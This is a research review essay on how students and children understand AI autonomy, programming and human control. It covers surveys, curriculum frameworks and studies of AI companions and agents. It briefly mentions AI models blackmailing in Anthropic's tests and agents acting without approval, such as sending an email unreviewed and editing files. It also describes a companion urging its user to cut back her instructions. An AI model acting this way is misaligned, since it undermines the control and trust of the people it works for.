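A smaller study, *In ChatGPT they trust*, interviewed 20 university students in Hong Kong. Most of them let ChatGPT relieve them of the work of learning, which the researchers classed as misuse. These students had a stronger perception of AI agency than the others. The sample is too small to support much more than further research. The study also leaves open whether seeing ChatGPT as an agent leads students to hand over their work, or whether handing over work makes ChatGPT seem more like an agent.

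### Technical and non-technical students

Non-STEM students were more likely than STEM students to answer as if AI searches for its replies. In *GenAI-101*, they made up 43% of the sample but 60% of the group whose typical answers described AI as a mix of search engine and person. That works out to about 39% of non-STEM students and about 20% of STEM students in that group. The 39% is more useful for a general-education course, because computer science students are far more common in this sample than in US higher education.

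The gap in overall knowledge was less clear. Once the researchers adjusted for factors such as gender, first language and how often students used chatbots, non-STEM students did not score reliably lower than computer science students in general. The computer science students from the AI course outscored even computer science students at other universities. Their course had not covered language models, so they may have learned about them from classmates or in their own time, or may have been more interested in AI to begin with.

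Non-STEM students also overestimated chatbots more often than other students did, on 36.9% of tasks compared with 31.5%. The researchers measured this by asking students how likely a chatbot was to complete each task, then comparing the answers with how well real chatbots had done. This difference, too, was no longer reliable after the researchers allowed for students' knowledge of AI and their backgrounds.

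In Turkey, technical students answered "I don't know" less often than other students, but they did not believe fewer myths. Tunga and colleagues compared 63 students of engineering and computing with 225 other students. Out of 18 statements, the technical students answered "I don't know" to 3.4 on average and the others to 5.1. The technical students correctly rejected more myths (9.3 against 8.1), but they also believed slightly more (5.3 against 4.9), though this last difference could be due to chance.

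The Turkish researchers found much the same when they compared students who had taken a course or other training in AI with those who had not. Those with training said "I don't know" less often, but they did not believe significantly fewer myths or reject significantly more. Teachers therefore should not assume that a confident answer is correct. The comparison does not show what effect the training had, because the students chose whether to take it and the researchers did not test them beforehand.

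These averages cover all 18 statements, including some unrelated to control, such as "AI is expensive." Tunga and colleagues do not break down "AI doesn't need humans" by subject, so their study cannot show whether technical students are more or less likely to think people are in charge.

### School pupils in Finland and Azerbaijan

*Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 195 pupils from ten classes in April and May 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Their teachers told them that it was not a test, and they wrote answers to five open questions, including what AI means and how it works. The researchers avoided phrases such as "teaching a computer", which would have revealed to pupils that computers can learn.

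The most common misconception was that AI is human-like, which appeared in the answers of 35 pupils (18%). One wrote that AI can have "its own emotions and personalities". Another 12 pupils (6%) described a machine with knowledge or intelligence installed in advance, and 10 (5%) did not describe technology. For one of these ten, AI meant thinking about "what you could do before doing anything." The other pupils, about seven in ten, gave answers outside these groups. Some understood AI fairly well, and others said they did not know.

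The answers about installed knowledge or intelligence, the group closest to the programming belief, contain more than one idea. A pupil who wrote that "AI is not learnt knowledge" was denying that AI learns. A pupil who called it "made intelligence, not intelligence that has manifested by itself" was saying, correctly, that people created it. None of the quoted answers in this group mentions instructions for the machine to follow.

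Language may have influenced these results. The Finnish word for a computer, "tietokone", literally means "knowledge machine", which could encourage children to think of it as having knowledge stored inside. The first part of "tekoäly", the word for AI, can mean either "artificial" or "an act", and several of the ten pupils who left out technology described AI as something a person does. The percentages could therefore differ in another language, even among children with the same understanding.

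*Finnish 5th and 6th grade students' pre-instructional conceptions of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Mertala, Fagerlund and Calderon, 2022) found that pupils' references to the role of data in training AI were "practically nonexistent". A child who doesn't know that AI learns from data has few ways to explain a machine's abilities, except that someone put them there or that the machine has a mind that can work things out.

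In *Conceptions of AI among K-12 Students in Azerbaijan*, Saarela, Karimov and colleagues asked 73 school students, with an average age of 15, the same five questions. Software sorted their answers into 12 topics, including autonomy. One student wrote that AI "can think for itself, make its own decisions, but is created by humans." Another wrote that it "uses all internet resources and brings us the most correct answer." Some of these older students did mention learning, including one who said AI learns from its mistakes and does not repeat them. The paper does not report how many students gave each kind of answer.

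### Younger pupils since ChatGPT

When children in Cyprus were asked to explain what AI is, few mentioned the people who make it or said that it works on its own. *What Do Children Think About AI?* (Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher, 2026) surveyed 233 pupils aged 9 to 12 between November 2023 and April 2024. Of these, 50 mentioned robots, 29 mentioned devices such as phones and 21 said that AI provides answers. Only 7 (3%) said that people develop or program it, and only 5 (2%) said that it works without people. Another 68 said that they did not know what AI is. Only seven of the 180 invited schools agreed to take part, so these pupils may not be typical even of Cyprus.

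Two Cypriot pupils used the idea of programming differently. One wrote that AI is "very smart but not smarter than a human because the human programmed it", treating programming as a limit on what the machine can do. The other described "robots that are programmed to help us by themselves without being controlled by anyone". A survey that treated "programmed" as a sign of belief in human control would put both pupils in the same category.

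A much larger Czech survey also found that children seldom describe AI as learning from data. Lazarová and Zikl, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Everyday Life of Younger School-Age Children*, surveyed 2,209 fifth-graders in May 2024. Asked how AI works, the pupils mostly said that a person gives it a task and it answers, or that it searches the internet. The first answer describes using a chatbot, and would be equally true whether the chatbot followed written rules, looked up its answers or had learned from data. About a year later, children in small discussion groups called AI a "smarter Google" and a "robot in a computer".

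Lazarová and Zikl also asked whether AI could be dangerous, and 76% of the pupils said yes. When those pupils explained why, 15% mentioned people misusing AI, for example for hacking or fraud, and 13% mentioned AI taking over or people losing control. Boys mentioned loss of control about twice as often as girls, 18% against 8%. Of these two kinds of answer, only the first has a person in charge of the AI. But the largest group, 36%, gave reasons too vague to classify. The question was also about what could happen, so a child who feared a takeover may still have thought that people control AI today.

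For another study, *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024), researchers asked children to explain how ChatGPT had answered the questions in a guessing game. The children most often compared it to a voice assistant, "like an advanced Alexa," or to a search engine such as Google. They were right that ChatGPT is limited by its data. One pointed out that the information needed to judge a claim "might not be in the software at the time." They also expected ChatGPT to be good at facts and calculations because it is a computer. That expectation could come from several different ideas of AI, including a calculator that follows written rules and an encyclopedia that stores answers.

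### Which of the three ideas the answers support

Of the three ideas, the data best support the view that students think AI's answers are stored somewhere or looked up. This idea appears among children, trainee teachers and undergraduates, and in responses to several different questions. There is much less direct evidence that students think a person wrote the rules. Some say people programmed AI, but they rarely say what the programming consists of.

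However, the programming belief could be common even though few students state it, because most of these studies asked open questions that gave students no reason to mention programmers. A child who answers "a robot" may assume that somebody programmed the robot. In Cyprus, 3% stated the belief, but the share who would agree with it if asked could be many times larger.

There is even less evidence on whether students think a person is in charge of AI, and it is mixed. Most of the Turkish students thought that AI needs humans, whereas the American technology students who discussed this mostly described AI as working independently. The two groups differed in country, subject and year, and they answered different questions, so we can't tell which difference explains the contrast. The two views may also be compatible, since a machine can need people to build it and then run unattended for months.

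Researchers could separate the three ideas by asking students three questions about a single chatbot reply. Did someone at the company write a rule that produced it? Did the reply already exist before anybody asked the question? If the company disliked the reply, could it ensure that the chatbot never gave a similar one again? For a language model working without web search, the correct answers are "no", "usually not" and "not with certainty". A student who holds the programming belief would say yes to the first question and probably to the third, while one who thinks the chatbot retrieves replies from a database would say yes to the second.

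## Which beliefs about AI autonomy do researchers and curricula count as mistakes?

Researchers and curriculum writers mostly agree that students should not think of AI as a kind of person, but they disagree about how much AI can do without people. Some count "AI can learn on its own" as a misconception, while others want students to know that AI systems work with varying degrees of autonomy. The same answer could therefore be wrong on one test and right on another.

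Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Myths, mis- and preconceptions of artificial intelligence*, reviewed earlier studies of learners' ideas about AI. They searched three research databases and Google Scholar in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and found 591 records. They kept 25 studies, all original research in English on students or teachers. Eight sampled university students, but six of those were about medical students and one was about informatics, so the review covers very few general-education students. Half of the 25 studies had 81 participants or fewer.

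The reviewers extracted 110 ideas from these studies. They took the ideas one at a time, adding each to an existing category if it was similar enough and otherwise starting a new one. This gave them 42 categories, which they grouped into 8 themes. Three experts also sorted the ideas, and their agreement was high, at 0.83 for the categories and 0.86 for the themes, where 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is only about which ideas belong together, because the experts did not rate whether the ideas were true.

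Some ideas on the list are plainly true, such as "AI algorithms make mistakes" and "AI is present in our daily lives", and Bewersdorff and colleagues point out that not every idea on it is wrong. They comment briefly on almost every category, without citing evidence, but don't mark individual ideas as right or wrong.

### Two opposite beliefs in one list

The review's theme on the autonomy of AI has only two categories. The first is the belief that AI can carry out tasks without human input. Bewersdorff and colleagues comment that this belief can lead learners to misunderstand what AI systems are and to overlook the people who make decisions about developing and using them. The second is the belief that AI cannot learn or function independently of humans. They say only that it is the opposite of the first. They do not say whether a teacher should correct the first belief, the second, or both.

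*In-service teachers' (mis)conceptions of artificial intelligence in K-12 science education* (Antonenko and Abramowitz, 2022) includes both beliefs and is the only source the review cites for the second. In the fall of 2021, 53 science teachers in the southeastern United States rated 36 statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Antonenko and Abramowitz counted 18 as accurate and 18 as misconceptions. They drew the statements from earlier publications, including Long and Magerko's 2020 paper on AI literacy competencies, and three researchers who use AI in their own work reviewed them.

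Six of the statements are about independence or danger. The published averages for misconceptions appear to be reversed, meaning a high number shows that the teachers rejected the statement. The table shows them reversed again so that a high number always means agreement.

| Statement | Answer key | Teachers' average agreement (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot function independently of humans | accurate | 2.66 |
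| AI cannot learn without human input | accurate | 3.32 |
| AI presents no danger to humans | accurate | 2.68 |
| AI can learn on its own | misconception | 3.51 |
| AI is dangerous | misconception | 2.75 |
| AI doesn't need humans | misconception | 2.13 |

On average, the teachers leaned towards agreeing both that AI can learn on its own and that it cannot learn without human input. In the answer key, one of these statements is correct and the other is wrong, but a teacher could reasonably believe both, because "on its own" may mean only that nobody writes the rules.

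Antonenko and Abramowitz use this sense themselves when they describe machine learning, in their introduction, as using data to improve a machine's intelligence "without human assistance". Yet they marked teachers wrong for agreeing that AI can learn on its own.

Antonenko and Abramowitz found that teachers who made more use of magazines about educational practice were less likely to reject "AI can learn on its own" (a fairly strong correlation of −0.52) and were worse overall at telling accurate statements from misconceptions. They infer that such magazines may spread myths about AI. That may be right, but on this statement the readers may simply have picked up an ordinary description of machine learning.

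Even within their own paper, Antonenko and Abramowitz classify two statements inconsistently. They list "AI algorithms have trouble with complex data" and "Like humans, AI algorithms make mistakes" as accurate in their tables, and call each a misconception in one passage of their results. These are probably slips, but they show how easily short, general statements can be misclassified.

The key counts "AI presents no danger to humans" as accurate, which is its hardest entry to defend. It also counts "AI is always biased" as accurate, and Antonenko and Abramowitz cite evidence that biased AI has discriminated against people in college admissions, housing and criminal justice. It is hard to see how such a system presents no danger. Teachers who agreed more strongly that AI is harmless also tended to be keener to use it in class (a correlation of 0.45), so the answer marked as correct may reflect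 enthusiasm more than knowledge.

### Marking the same answers in 2026

Antonenko and Abramowitz's examples of AI included planning a route, sorting junk mail and suggesting products. AI agents have since made the claim "AI can carry out tasks without human input" much more plausible. Suppose someone tells an agent to organise a conference for 200 people. Over several hours it compares venues, emails them, finds that its first choice is booked, and tries another. No person directs these steps, but a person set the task and gave the agent an email account and a budget, and a company trained the model.

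The agent works "without human input" during the hours it spends emailing venues, but everything that had to happen first needed people. "AI cannot function independently of humans", which earned a point in 2021, is therefore true of the preparation but not of the emailing. Neither statement is a good test question any more unless it names a system and a stage of its work.

A scale would also suit AI autonomy better than a true-or-false judgment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role and describes how the user can exert control at each one. The user may be a human or another AI, so the instruction that starts an agent's work need not come directly from a person.

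Bewersdorff and colleagues' reply to people who find AI unpredictable also needs revising. They cite a 2020 study of teachers who considered AI technically complex and its results hard to predict, and they respond that AI systems "are designed and programmed by humans" and that people can make them transparent and explainable. This is a fair description of a small spam filter, but not of a large language model. Even a program that a person wrote in full can be hard to predict, as Turing's was.

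Bewersdorff and colleagues make a similar comment about the worry that nobody can keep up with AI or control its advance, which came from a 2017 study of reactions to the Go match between Google DeepMind's program and a human champion. They write that this worry can stem from a lack of understanding, and in some people it probably does. But Norbert Wiener had much the same worry in 1960 because he understood how the checkers programs learned. The worry alone is therefore not evidence of a misconception, though researchers can test whether someone's reasons for it are accurate.

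Other warnings in the review are more relevant today. One is that learners who see AI as fully autonomous may forget the people involved. If the conference agent sends the guests' home addresses to the wrong hotel, someone who thinks it acts entirely by itself may never ask who gave it the addresses, or why it could send them without approval. These earlier decisions matter more when an agent can do more alone.

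The review's warnings about anthropomorphism also still apply. Working for hours without direction is not evidence that an agent wants the conference to go well, though it may look that way.

### What the new framework for schools teaches

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission have written an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. They released a draft, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD / European Commission, 2025), in May 2025. According to Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on it before the final version appeared in June 2026.

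The framework matters for marking because it will contribute to PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. PISA will assess media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026).

The draft handles autonomy better than the older lists do. One of its knowledge statements is that machines learn by inferring how to generate outputs, and that they do so "with varying levels of autonomy". This wording follows the European Union's AI Act, whose legal definition of an AI system includes varying levels of autonomy. Another statement is that AI relies on humans to design algorithms, collect and label data, and moderate harmful content. The two statements are compatible because the first is about how AI systems run and the second is about how people build and maintain them.

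The draft also explains that biases may go undetected in training data and that AI can then reproduce them when it makes decisions about people. So its statement that AI reflects human choices cannot mean that AI reflects only what people intended.

The final version, OECD / European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), includes a classroom exercise on the difference between programming and training. Pupils direct a classmate, who plays a robot, to sort pictures of trash by fixed criteria. They then show the "robot" pictures that do not match the criteria and watch what happens. Afterwards, they discuss how a system could use patterns in data, such as the results of a class survey, to sort better. At the most basic level of this competence, learners recognise that people can program some AI systems with specific rules, while others learn patterns from data.

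The same document blurs this distinction elsewhere. In an exercise meant to discourage anthropomorphism, advanced learners practise explaining how AI tools produce their outputs in terms of "programmed processes rather than human qualities". The phrase presumably means that the processes are mechanical, but a student who has learned from the trash exercise that some AI is programmed and some is trained could take it to mean that a chatbot follows written rules. Bewersdorff and colleagues, by contrast, warn that a definition of AI centred on programming and robotics is too narrow. Replacing "programmed processes" with "calculations" would still have discouraged anthropomorphism, without suggesting that chatbots follow written rules.

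Another phrase, in the part of the final OECD / European Union framework about shaping AI, has a similar problem. Learners are meant to see AI systems as "deliberate and human-driven, rather than inevitable". The contrast with "inevitable" shows the intended point, which is that people at companies chose to build these systems and could have built different ones, or none. But a system that someone built deliberately can still do things that nobody wanted. The same part of the framework has students test AI systems against criteria and suggest improvements, and there would be much less reason to do this if everything the systems did were deliberate.

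A recommendation from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, includes the principle that AI reflects its developers' values and the context that shaped it. This is a sensible reminder that AI is not neutral, but it is too strong as a factual claim. The blackmail in Anthropic's tests showed that AI can act against its developers' values.

These documents also borrow from one another. The OECD and the Commission list UNESCO's AI competencies for students among the frameworks they built on, and Long and Magerko's paper supplied some of the ideas in the teachers' survey. If several curricula describe human control in similar words, they may be drawing on the same sources, so the similarity does not show that several groups of experts checked the claim separately.

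### Who is responsible and who determines what happens

Unlike the other knowledge statements in the OECD / European Commission draft, "humans must be responsible for decisions that reflect human judgment and ethical considerations" is a claim about what people ought to do. The draft also states that humans collect and label training data, which someone could check by visiting the people who do the work. That kind of check could not show that humans must be responsible. Yet the draft puts both statements under "knowledge", which it describes as including facts, concepts, ideas and processes.

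The final version may still mix norms with knowledge. *Your AILit Framework is Here!*, a summary Rostan wrote with the help of AI agents, lists four categories of knowledge instead of the draft's five. It omits the category on work and human roles, which contained the statement about responsibility, but it still includes the norm that AI must be understood, audited and regulated. The Council of Europe separates norms from knowledge more clearly, with one group of principles for a foundational understanding of AI and another that includes responsibility.

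People are often responsible for things they did not determine. If a cook leaves fish out overnight and a customer falls ill, the restaurant's owner may be responsible, even if the owner was at home and had told the cook not to do it. This responsibility doesn't imply that the owner controls the cook's every movement. The rule exists partly because the owner lacks that control, and it gives the owner a reason to train the cook and check the fridge.

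The case for teaching that humans are responsible for AI is similar. Developers choose the data, companies decide what to release, and users decide what to hand over, and all will take more care if they expect to answer for the results. Students who learn this norm can answer anyone who tries to escape blame by saying that the computer decided. The OECD and the Commission add that AI does not truly understand context or human values, so people have to make some judgements themselves, including whether an AI tool's benefits to society outweigh its harms. Rowe notes that in the final framework, refusing to use AI can be a responsible choice. Refusal is a form of control that people keep however capable the system becomes, at least when the choice is really theirs.

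The norm is more useful when people cannot determine everything an AI does. In the final framework, students discuss when human judgement should override a self-driving car, and set checkpoints at which a team compares AI output with the team's goals. Overrides and checkpoints are needed only because an AI can do things people don't want.

The norm has a limit, because a person responsible for a system needs a realistic chance to influence it. It would be unfair to hold a nurse responsible for every recommendation from a system that produces them faster than anyone can read. Responsibility should then probably lie mostly with whoever bought the system and decided how the hospital would use it. A lesson that teaches only that "humans are responsible" doesn't address which people are responsible in cases like this.

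A teacher of ten-year-olds might still prefer to say "people control AI" because it is simpler, but this makes human responsibility depend on a claim that students may soon see fail. If students learn that people are responsible because they determine what AI does, and then watch an agent do something nobody asked for, they could conclude that nobody is responsible. The trash exercise suggests that beginners can understand a more accurate explanation. After the "robot" puts a picture in the wrong bin, the teacher can ask whether anyone wanted that to happen, and then who should fix it.

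## Can someone think AI is programmed and also think it has a will of its own?

Yes, someone can think that people programmed a machine and also that it wants things. Children as young as five have described a robot in both ways within a few seconds, and adults who set up their own AI companions sometimes do the same. A student who says that AI is programmed may therefore still think that it has wishes or makes its own decisions.

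### Children explaining robots and toys

In *Does it "want" or "was it programmed to..."?*, Levy and Mioduser (2007) asked six Israeli kindergarten children to explain what a small Lego robot was doing. The children also programmed the robot over five sessions, about a week apart. They dragged pictures on a screen to make rules, such as one that made the robot back away when its sensor detected light.

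The researchers called an explanation technological if it was about the robot's sensors, movements or program, and psychological if it gave the robot wishes, feelings or knowledge. Ron gave a technological explanation when he said that the robot knew how "to do what the computer tells him." Naomi gave a psychological one when she watched the robot travel around the edge of a white page on a dark rug and explained that "he doesn't want to see the rug." The table shows how many children gave each kind of explanation before the interviewer asked about details, though some answers are missing.

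| What the robot did | Technological | Mixed | Psychological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a flashlight out of a cave | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Traveled around the edge of a white page | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Flashed its light on dark spots, and turned in circles when it wore a hat | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Crossed a checkerboard, moving differently with and without a hat | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In Levy and Mioduser's study, most of the children gave a mechanical explanation of how a robot left a cave, which took only one rule. Explaining the robot on the page took two rules, one for light surfaces and one for dark, and every child's explanation included wishes or feelings. "He wants to stay on the white," for example, covers both rules in fewer words. Levy and Mioduser think that children bring in wishes and feelings when a mechanism becomes too complicated for them to follow.

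The last two robots followed even more rules, but fewer of the children's explanations were purely psychological. Levy and Mioduser suggest that by then the children had learned more from programming. But all the children saw the robots in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of practice from that of the particular robots.

Adults' questions also affected children's explanations. When the interviewer asked about something a child had left out, such as what the robot did at the rug, 19 of 22 explanations were purely technological and none was purely psychological. But a question about what happens at the rug invites an answer about movement. Naomi replied, "He turns again," which counted as technological. Soon afterward she was again saying that the robot didn't want to see the rug, so the question may not have changed what she believed.

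Levy and Mioduser warn that six children are too few to show how common any of this is, so their study is more useful for showing what one child can think. Mali had programmed the robot to be "afraid of the flashlight". A week later she said that the robot on the page ran away from the rug, then added that the rug was like the dark and the page was like the light. She understood what the sensor was detecting and still found fear a convenient way to explain the robot's behavior.

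Children have also argued about whether electronic toys are alive. *The Second Self* (Turkle, 1984) describes a seven-year-old, Robert, playing tic-tac-toe on a beach against a toy called Merlin. Merlin was programmed to make occasional mistakes, so a trick that beat it once usually failed the next time. When the trick failed for Robert, he called Merlin a "cheating machine", said that anything that cheats is alive, and threw it into the sand. Greg, eight, answered that someone had taught Merlin to play but that it didn't know whether it had won or lost. Jenny, six, said that "knowing is part of cheating."

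Other children thought a toy could have a mind even though its abilities came from somewhere else. Tucker, who was six, accused Merlin of cheating when he wasn't looking. But when Turkle asked whether Merlin was alive, he said, "No. It's the batteries." Eight-year-old Adam thought a toy called Simon was happy when it won and sad when it lost, but that someone had to program these feelings into it by putting in a "feelings cassette".

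These children often talked about a toy as if it had a mind when it surprised or frustrated them. Opening the toy didn't help them explain it any other way, since all they found was a chip or two, some batteries and some wire. Another toy, Speak and Spell, seemed to have a mind of its own because a programming mistake stopped it from turning off until it had finished reading out ten words. Laura, who was six, pressed all the buttons she could and panicked.

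Turkle also asked 88 children aged 4 to 14 whether various objects were alive. For ordinary objects, 68% gave physical reasons, such as movement, and 11% gave psychological ones. For computers and computer toys, 17% gave physical reasons and 67% gave psychological ones. A child could give a psychological reason for either answer, for example by saying that a computer is not alive because it has no feelings.

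Children who were used to computers gave psychological reasons more often than newcomers did (92% against 57%). This seems to contradict Levy and Mioduser, who thought experience made children's explanations more technological. But the studies asked different questions, "Is it alive?" and "What is it doing?", and a child who writes a robot's rules can see much more of how it works than one who plays with a sealed toy. Age may also explain part of the gap, because children over eight gave psychological reasons more often than younger ones, and the experienced children may have been older.

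Adults were calmer about tic-tac-toe. Turkle thought this was because almost all of them knew a mechanical way to play, so they could easily say that machines do only what they are programmed to do. Computers that played chess or seemed creative led to heated arguments. If she was right, people find it easiest to believe that a machine only follows its programming when they can imagine the program, and few can do that for a chatbot.

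### Why the two views can coexist

One explanation is that describing a machine as having wishes helps people predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle work out its next move from its program, but assuming that the computer wants to protect its queen is much quicker. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* makes a similar point about ChatGPT, whose answers people can predict by treating it as a helpful and honest assistant with beliefs and goals.

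The same paper describes the further argument that if these predictions keep succeeding, the best explanation is that the beliefs and goals are real. But people can use the shortcut without accepting this, just as a gardener can say that a plant "wants" more light. The intentional stance explains the kindergarten results well, since the children turned to wishes when the rules became hard to follow. It explains Robert's behavior less well, because throwing Merlin into the sand did not help him predict its next move.

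Robert may have been reacting to Merlin as he would to a person who cheated. People can respond to machines socially without believing that they have minds. One of the best examples is ELIZA, a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating people's words back to them. If someone typed "I am happy", it might ask why they were telling it they were happy. Turkle reports that many of Weizenbaum's students and colleagues confided in ELIZA and wanted to be alone with it, although they knew it could not understand them. Some people avoided questions they expected to confuse it, so as not to spoil the illusion.

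*The Embodied Hijack* cites a review that found, across many studies, that users attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems had none. They did so most reliably when a system used language and responded to the user's actions.

Some people, however, do believe both things, because one belief is about where the machine came from and the other is about what it is doing now. A student may go to the library at two o'clock because the school timetable requires it, but still choose which book to open. Adam, for example, seems to have thought that Simon's feelings came from a cassette somebody had put in, but were Simon's own once they were there.

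Whether these two beliefs conflict depends partly on what someone thinks about free will. Turkle describes two college students who took an introductory programming course. Steve saw that programmed systems could seem autonomous, and began to wonder whether his own sense of autonomy was an illusion. Paul considered the same idea but rejected it, and came to see the programmed computer as the opposite of a human being. Both students would presumably have agreed that computers are programmed, but only Paul thought this set computers apart from people.

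Asking a person directly whether the machine really wants anything can help show which explanation fits them. Someone who is using a shortcut or responding out of social habit will probably admit that it doesn't, while someone who believes it does will probably defend the idea.

### People who build their own AI companions

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) asked a similar question of a woman who had programmed part of her AI companion. They interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified companions using general-purpose language models. The women had added features such as long-term memory, web access and timers that start the model while the user is away. Nine described the companion as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before they started.

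One participant, P10, had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. Later, after a timer had started her AI companion, it searched the school's website without her asking, which moved her. The interviewers asked whether her feelings would change if she knew that a program or preset rule had triggered the behavior. She said no, because although "waking him up was programmed", what he did next was "something he decided at that moment."

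P10's distinction partly matches how this kind of software works. Feng and colleagues also read the code and instructions of twelve publicly available projects, including a companion called pulse. In pulse, a timer regularly starts a language model, which then chooses whether to explore, create something, contact the user or rest. A person wrote the timer and the options, but nobody wrote a rule for each choice.

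P10's companion could have made the search without wanting anything. P10 had told it about the school and let it search the web, and its model had been trained, perhaps on many examples of people taking an interest in each other's regrets. Feng and colleagues did not check how her system worked, so they couldn't say what led to the search.

Other participants were more like ELIZA's users. P1 said she knew that AI has no consciousness, but that her companion "feels more like a being with a soul". P2 wanted her companion to have an independent personality, and accepted that the personality might be simulated. Even among ten people, some seem to have believed that the companion made its own decisions, while others felt as if it did but didn't believe it.

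These women saw their companions as independent but still controlled them. After P1's companion changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection, she took away its permission to edit anything. P6 let hers act freely in many ways but required it to ask before spending money. Sometimes the companions influenced the women. P3 deleted much of her companion's instructions after it told her they were too controlling.

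Feng and colleagues recruited all ten of their participants through one social media platform, and sought people who already had long relationships with AI companions they had customized. Their study shows that people can understand how an AI works and still see its output as a decision, but not how common this is.

### Students handing tasks to an agent

People can also want more control over an AI agent without thinking that it has a will. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, browse the web and send messages. These were not general-education students. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account.

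After each task, the students answered several questions on a scale of 1 to 5, including how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table gives the averages.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
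| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In the email task, OpenClaw sent the message without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students described this as a risk. Pochampally and colleagues had rated the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, but students could look at that file before submitting it, whereas they could not take back an email. The researchers therefore suggest that students are most cautious about actions that they can't undo and that other people will see.

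The paper calls the students' reaction "delegation regret", which means being unhappy that an agent acted without permission even though it did the job well. Eight students were also surprised that OpenClaw had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them.

The evidence for regret is weaker than the evidence that students wanted to approve the email. No rating measured regret directly. The researchers inferred it from students' answers to a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invited complaints. The email also had the lowest score for success, so its quality may explain some of the lost trust. The task was to send an email, so OpenClaw had arguably done what it was told. One student acknowledged this ("Even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email") but still thought it should have waited for someone to review the message.

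The study did not measure whether students thought OpenClaw was programmed or had a will of its own. But the same students' wish to approve the same agent's actions rose to 4.65 for the email and fell to 2.50 for the next task. They are unlikely to have changed their minds twice about what kind of thing OpenClaw was. The action it was about to take seems to have mattered much more.

Every student did the tasks in the same order, so fatigue or familiarity may have affected the ratings, though neither would easily explain a rise followed by a sharp fall. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical people to be at least as cautious, which is plausible, but students who overestimate what an agent can do might check it less.

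### How many people think chatbots are conscious?

Survey researchers have also asked whether AI is conscious, meaning that it has experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. Being conscious is different from having a will, since something could feel pain without being able to pursue a goal.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because some people gave much higher figures. The median estimate of the chance that AI systems would have it by 2100 was 60% among the public and 70% among the researchers.

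Other reports make belief in conscious chatbots sound far more common. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) says that most participants in two surveys, one by Colombatto and Fleming in 2024 and one by Kang and colleagues in 2025, claimed that ChatGPT was conscious. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes the Colombatto and Fleming survey more cautiously, saying that most people allowed "some possibility" of consciousness in language models.

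The cautious description fits the results from Dreksler and colleagues. A median of 5% means that at least half of respondents put the chance at 5% or more, so they allowed some possibility, even though many of them thought it very unlikely. A headline could accurately report either fact, but readers would get opposite impressions depending on which one it reported.

It is not clear whether using chatbots makes people more likely to think that chatbots are conscious. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes a US study in which people who were more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to language models. Talking to a chatbot may have persuaded them, or people who already found chatbots humanlike may have chosen to use chatbots more. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some people to use a chatbot for several weeks and others not to. Knowing how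 AI works may have a different effect from using it, since the AI researchers' median answer for current systems was lower than the public's.

*AI models as consciousness attributors* cites a survey in which signs of emotion and self-reflection in a chatbot's text had more effect than apparent knowledge on whether people thought it was conscious. The same sign made some people more likely to see consciousness and others less likely, so students may react in opposite ways to a chatbot that writes about its feelings.

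### What a "yes" to "AI is programmed" leaves open

A student who says AI is programmed probably thinks people helped make it. Adam, Paul and P10 would all have said so about their machines. But Adam thought his toy had feelings, P10 thought her companion made decisions, and Paul thought of computers as the opposite of people.

People who say that AI is programmed may still be less likely, on average, to think it has a will. None of these studies can settle this, because none has answers to both questions from a representative group of people. They show that a person can hold both beliefs, but not how common this is.

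Answering "yes" to "Is it programmed?" also doesn't show how much control someone wants. The computer science students presumably knew that people had written OpenClaw's software, but they wanted to approve its email before it went out. A teacher or pollster who wants to know what students think about control therefore has to ask about it separately, preferably by naming a particular action, as in "Should it be able to send an email without asking you?" Researchers can also describe an AI as more or less autonomous, and separately as more or less able to feel, to see which changes the rules people want.

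## When an AI causes harm, whom do people hold responsible?

When an AI causes harm, people tend to spread responsibility among the company that made it, the person who used it and often the AI itself. The belief that AI does only what it is programmed to do seems to imply that its programmers should take the blame for any harm, and that rules to prevent harm should be aimed at developers. In experiments, people do blame careless developers heavily, but they blame a user who orders a crime even more.

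When an AI causes harm, a student who thinks it only follows instructions might blame whoever gave the instructions rather than whoever wrote the code. With a chatbot, the instructions can come from the user. Similarly, few people would blame a photocopier's manufacturer if someone used the machine to copy banknotes.

### Cause, blame and compensation

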